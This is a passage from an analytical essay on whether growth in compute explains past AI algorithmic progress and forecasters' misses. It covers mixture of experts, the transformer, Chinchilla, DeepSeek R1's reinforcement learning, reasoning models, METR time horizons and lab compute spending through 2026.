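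Other omissions might strengthen the reply. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Forethought thinks this is likely but found no conclusive evidence.

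### Whether discovery needed large compute

A method can help more at large scale and still take little compute to discover. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a review from the University of Chicago, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classified well-known methods as compute-dependent if most of their benefit came at high compute, and as compute-independent if they helped about equally at every scale. They estimated each method's compute-equivalent gain from published results, then tested some of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2. A compute-equivalent gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute.

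| Method | Classification | Published gain | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some others) | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model answers) | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
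| Rotary embeddings (mark the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network steady) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

The published gains support the view that algorithmic progress depends on compute. When the gains are multiplied together, compute-dependent methods account for 86 to 89 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar share, 88 percent, but the two results aren't independent because the transformer dominates both.

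The review's own experiments are weaker evidence. The compute-dependent methods improved with model size but never beat the plain model, and the larger test model was only about twice the size of the smaller one. The two supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model. When Sanderson and colleagues combined them with a faster way of running attention on the chips, the gain fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold. This suggests that some improvements fade as models grow, which is a different kind of scale dependence and doesn't support the compute explanation.

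Henry Josephson, a member of the Chicago team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Josephson wrote that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", and credited compute-dependent methods with perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain. But the review itself says that researchers may often first identify such methods in smaller experiments.

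The transformer's history fits the careful version of the claim. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the larger of Google's two original transformers took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's total. That transformer performed about as well as a translation system trained with 50 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues later found that transformers had a clear advantage even in training runs thousands of times smaller. Google found the transformer with a good idea and a modest amount of compute, although other companies needed enormous amounts to get the most out of it.

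Chinchilla fits Josephson's version better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many large, expensive experiments.

Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, whose model of AI takeoff built on Cotra's. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale training runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which would have been a lot of compute a few years ago. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any discovery at a leading company would then count as compute-dependent.

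Growing compute can also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly with the compute now available that researchers could hardly miss it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, by contrast, that companies may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for methods suited to small training runs and found some. If so, small-scale methods have a weak record partly because researchers focused on large-scale ones.

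### Experiments as an input to research

The second way compute affects algorithmic progress is by limiting how many experiments researchers can run. Experiments use most of AI companies' research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that they used about 90 percent of OpenAI's in 2024, with only 10 percent going to final training runs.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues turns this into a formula. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the compute used for experiments. They assume that

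growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, or

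growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If experiments grow faster than this, the fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up until the two sides balance again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any imbalance disappears within months when compute grows at its historical rate.

The last step brings in time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. They treat it as a power of effective compute, A × C, so its growth rate is a fixed multiple, γ, of the growth rates of A and C added together. If experimental compute and training compute grow at the same rate, then

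growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, to 2.1-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 1.9-fold. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen months.

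The result assumes that compute is the only scarce input to research, which is contestable. It also assumes that experiments and training runs take constant shares of compute, and that AI systems can't speed up research simply by supplying more labour. The test on the Llama and Qwen models held algorithms fixed, so it doesn't show whether more experiments produce better algorithms.

Past data can hardly settle whether algorithmic gains depend on compute, because researchers and chips increased together and their effects are very hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies rose two- to threefold a year, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

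### What a forecaster would have needed to know

Even if most algorithmic progress would have been impossible without growing compute, a forecaster who knew how much compute would grow would not necessarily have predicted the better algorithms. They would also have needed to know that new methods would appear and that those methods would help more at larger scale.

Chinchilla's gain required the compute for large training runs. But in 2021 most developers still followed the old scaling advice, and a forecaster who knew the exact compute of every 2022 model would have had no reason to expect that advice to be corrected. The correction accounted for most of the crowd's miss on MMLU.

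The transformer is a better case for the compute explanation. By 2021, anyone forecasting language models had several years of transformers to extrapolate from. A forecaster who drew a line from GPT-2 through GPT-3 and extended it to larger training runs would have included the transformer's growing advantage and attributed it to compute. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that a series of increasingly large transformers shows rapid algorithmic progress when compared with LSTMs but none when compared with other transformers.

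Such a forecaster had less algorithmic progress left to miss than the usual threefold annual rate implies. If the remaining rate was about twofold a year, compute accounts for most of the superforecasters' shortfall in effective compute, but less than half of Cotra's. Better data and post-training would raise the rate again and reduce compute's share of both shortfalls.

Cotra and the superforecasters' tournament both used the AlexNet measure of efficiency instead. Because the compute needed to match AlexNet shrank every year, that measure largely misses methods whose benefits appear in large training runs. Someone who combined the true compute figures with the AlexNet trend would still have underestimated how much that compute could do.

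Minerva's gains on MATH from training on technical text also don't fit well with the claim that algorithmic gains depend on compute. In log-odds, which allow for how low the scores started, the smallest model gained more than the largest (2.4 compared with 1.7), although it also trained on more of this text. The gains look scale-dependent when measured in points, because the largest model gained about twice as many as the smallest.

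Compute errors explain the largest share of the forecast misses under Whitfill and colleagues' model. With the actual annual growth rates from Alexander's review, 3.6-fold for compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms, λ/β is about 0.86. The superforecasters expected compute to grow 1.3-fold a year, and the model gives algorithmic progress of only 1.25-fold at that rate. They expected 1.5-fold, which is more than the model gives, so under this model their compute error accounts for their whole shortfall. Cotra expected compute to grow 2.8-fold a year up to 2025, and the model then gives algorithmic progress of 2.4-fold, well above the 1.3-fold Cotra assumed. Even if the model is right, compute's share of Cotra's shortfall rises only from 24 to about 44 percent.

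These shares also assume that the forecaster knew the value of λ/β, which Whitfill and colleagues could infer only from data up to 2025. The best record available in 2020 was Hernandez and Brown's comparison of growth in compute and efficiency, which gives a ratio of about 0.26. If a forecaster had fully believed that compute drives algorithmic progress, known that compute would grow 3.6-fold a year and applied this ratio, they would have predicted algorithmic progress of 1.4-fold a year, barely more than Cotra predicted.

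## Reasoning models and the faster progress since 2024

In September 2024, AI companies began releasing reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and progress on several measures then sped up. Most of the best models of this period used only a little more training compute than GPT-4. The compute explanation therefore fits this period poorly if "compute" means the size of the training run. It fits better if "compute" includes all of a laboratory's chip use, though forecasters would have struggled to use that definition.

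### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method in its paper on the model R1, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained in the ordinary way to predict text, and set it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek then adjusted its parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, giving each attempt a weight:

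weight = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems.

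DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no examples of good reasoning. Its answers still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, because attempts with more working and checking were more often right. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

This training took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, 3.6 percent of the 2.79 million used for DeepSeek-V3. If the chips worked equally efficiently in both cases, that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's total. DeepSeek then trained R1, again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, starting with a small set of example answers based partly on R1-Zero's output. Work on the two models took 147,000 chip-hours in total, which DeepSeek estimated to cost $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3.

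As with Minerva, a few percent more compute raised a mathematics score several times. V3's much larger training run was still necessary, because without it the model would have produced few correct attempts to learn from. But a forecaster who knew V3's exact training compute and nothing about the new method would have had no reason to expect a score of 77.9 percent.

### o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, three months after releasing a preview of its first, o1. In OpenAI's own test, o3 raised the record on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, from 2 to about 25 percent. Yet o3 took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Inference compute probably accounts for part of the jump. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released in April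 2025 and it scored only about 10 percent. One likely reason is that OpenAI had let the model work much longer on each problem.

GPT-5 is a clearer case. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend.

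Epoch AI explains the reversal with round numbers. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, say $200 million worth compared with $2 million. New reasoning methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, so a developer could match the earlier performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

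OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that this would have taken too long and used too much compute for experiments, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Larger training runs still improved models, but reasoning methods were a cheaper way to do so. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to predict how well a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute should perform, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded the prediction.

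GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but those runs no longer reliably produced the best models. Epoch AI likewise wrote in its 2026 review of algorithmic progress that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth".

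Like the figure for gpt-oss-20b, the one for GPT-5 may leave out the compute of any larger model that wrote some of GPT-5's training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much this matters.

### How much progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of AI ability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a general index that combines many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the speed-up may not extend to other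 kinds of work.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

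A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year. For a doubling time of seven months, that factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Extending the old trend from early 2025 would have produced a forecast well below the actual result in November 2026. METR measured a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At the old rate, three doublings over the next 21 months would bring that to a little under 7 hours. Starting instead from the 110 minutes METR measured for o3, released in April 2025, gives about 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reached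 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

Cotra got closer in January 2026 by allowing for some acceleration. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24. Within weeks, Anthropic's next model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November result suggests it was only slightly too low, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. The reasoning in both cases was based on past time horizons, with no mention of compute.

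The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the older tasks, and the range for the model with a 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate seems more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published under the name ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent.

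However, increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is not equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so it may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the later acceleration.

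A more serious doubt is whether the measure reflects ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, both for an 80 percent chance of success. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. Real tasks are messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Forecasts about benchmarks were too low in this period, but forecasts about AI's usefulness at work may not have been too low by as much.

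### Whether any measure of compute sped up as much

Until early 2025, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year while time horizons grew 3.3-fold, so a tenfold rise in compute went with roughly a sixfold rise in time horizon. If that relation had held, compute would have had to grow about 18-fold a year for time horizons to grow tenfold a year. Most measures of compute grew far more slowly.

| Measure | Growth per year |
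|---|---|
| Training compute of most of the best models, 2023–2025 | At most 1.6-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | 4-fold |
| Worldwide capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| Training compute of the largest runs | 4- to 5-fold |
| Time horizon, reported in November 2026 | 10-fold |

The chip figure, which is lower than the rate during 2023, comes from Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The figure for agents is from Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Based on the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated the company's total compute at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the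 end of 2025.

A forecaster who applied the old relation between compute and time horizons to the true training compute of the best models would have predicted that time horizons would grow about 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years. Better compute figures would have made this forecast worse. Using OpenAI's total computing power instead, the forecaster would have predicted threefold growth a year, which is close to the old trend and well below what happened.

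Some narrower measures of compute did speed up enough that they could explain the faster progress. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold in a year. That pace could not last, because post-training compute started at about 1 percent of pre-training compute and would match it after two tenfold increases. While the pace lasted, reasoning post-training was the fastest-growing part of training compute, and it is the best candidate for a compute-based explanation for the acceleration.

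Use of AI by AI researchers has grown even faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents run on inference compute, and using them may well speed up research. But researchers presumably use them more because the agents have become good enough to be worth using, so at least part of this growth is a result of progress.

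Anthropic's compute spending also accelerated in 2026. Epoch AI cites a report that the company spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter, and Josh You puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that pace, spending would grow elevenfold in a year. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, since an hour on a chip cost about 30 percent more by May, and part went to serving customers. The increase also came too late to explain the acceleration of 2025, when time horizons were already growing 6.5-fold a year.

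### The case for counting total compute

A defender of the compute explanation can reply that the final training run is no longer the right measure of compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but its projected spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

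Recent financial figures show how much spending counting only the final training run leaves out. Epoch AI breaks down the finances of Anthropic, using reported projections, and of two Chinese firms, using their stock-market filings.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Compute for serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
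| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All three spent more on developing models than on running them for customers. The published breakdown does not separate final training runs from experiments, but experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A reasoning method that saves ten times its cost in the final run may have taken hundreds of failed experiments to find.

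Estimates of AI's contribution to Anthropic's recent progress can depend heavily on whether they account for growth in the compute used for experiments. METR studied the company from inside and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI doing part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. Allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share below half.

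Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour fixed, doubling the pace would take 4.7 times as much research compute (2^(1/0.45)). With compute fixed, it would take 3.5 times as much labour. Both increases are plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

But the formula can't show that compute caused the acceleration since 2024. OpenAI's computing power had already grown about fourfold in 2024, and under this formula, a fourfold rise in research compute would by itself have increased the pace of progress by almost 90 percent. Yet time horizons grew only slightly faster that year than before, presumably because new ideas were also becoming harder to find, which offset much of the benefit. If so, steady fourfold growth only maintains the pace of progress, and something else must explain the acceleration.

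Tom Davidson, whose model of AI takeoff built on Cotra's, thinks reinforcement learning partly explains the recent speed-up in AI progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson writes that some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, without more research effort. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow research later.

### What the falling cost of AI adds

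Inference compute makes total compute even harder to use in a forecast, because the amount needed for a fixed result falls so quickly. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at about 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

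Cheaper hardware explains little of this. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which accounts for about a tenth of a 13-fold fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest must come from better models, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out, in favour of the compute explanation, that many record scores were possible only with models that cost more to run. More inference compute can produce a result earlier, as it probably did for o3 on FrontierMath. A year later the same result may cost a tenth as much. A forecaster would have needed to predict both how much companies would spend per answer and how fast the cost of the same result would fall.

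### A definition that forecasters could have used

The compute explanation fits the period since 2024 only if it counts compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference as well as pre-training. That is a reasonable definition of what AI progress requires, but it was almost useless to a forecaster in 2021 or 2022. The estimates of OpenAI's total computing power begin at the end of 2023, and the breakdowns of company spending cover 2025. Anthropic did not propose publishing regular figures on how it allocates compute until 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that even METR's inside study appeared with most of its strongest evidence removed.

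Forecasters had public estimates of the compute used in training runs, and could have guessed at total compute from chip sales and company budgets. But even if they had known the true totals for 2025, they had no earlier totals from which to work out what a lab could achieve with that much compute. They would also have needed to guess that a post-training stage using a few percent of the main run's compute would improve some scores more than a much larger main run would.
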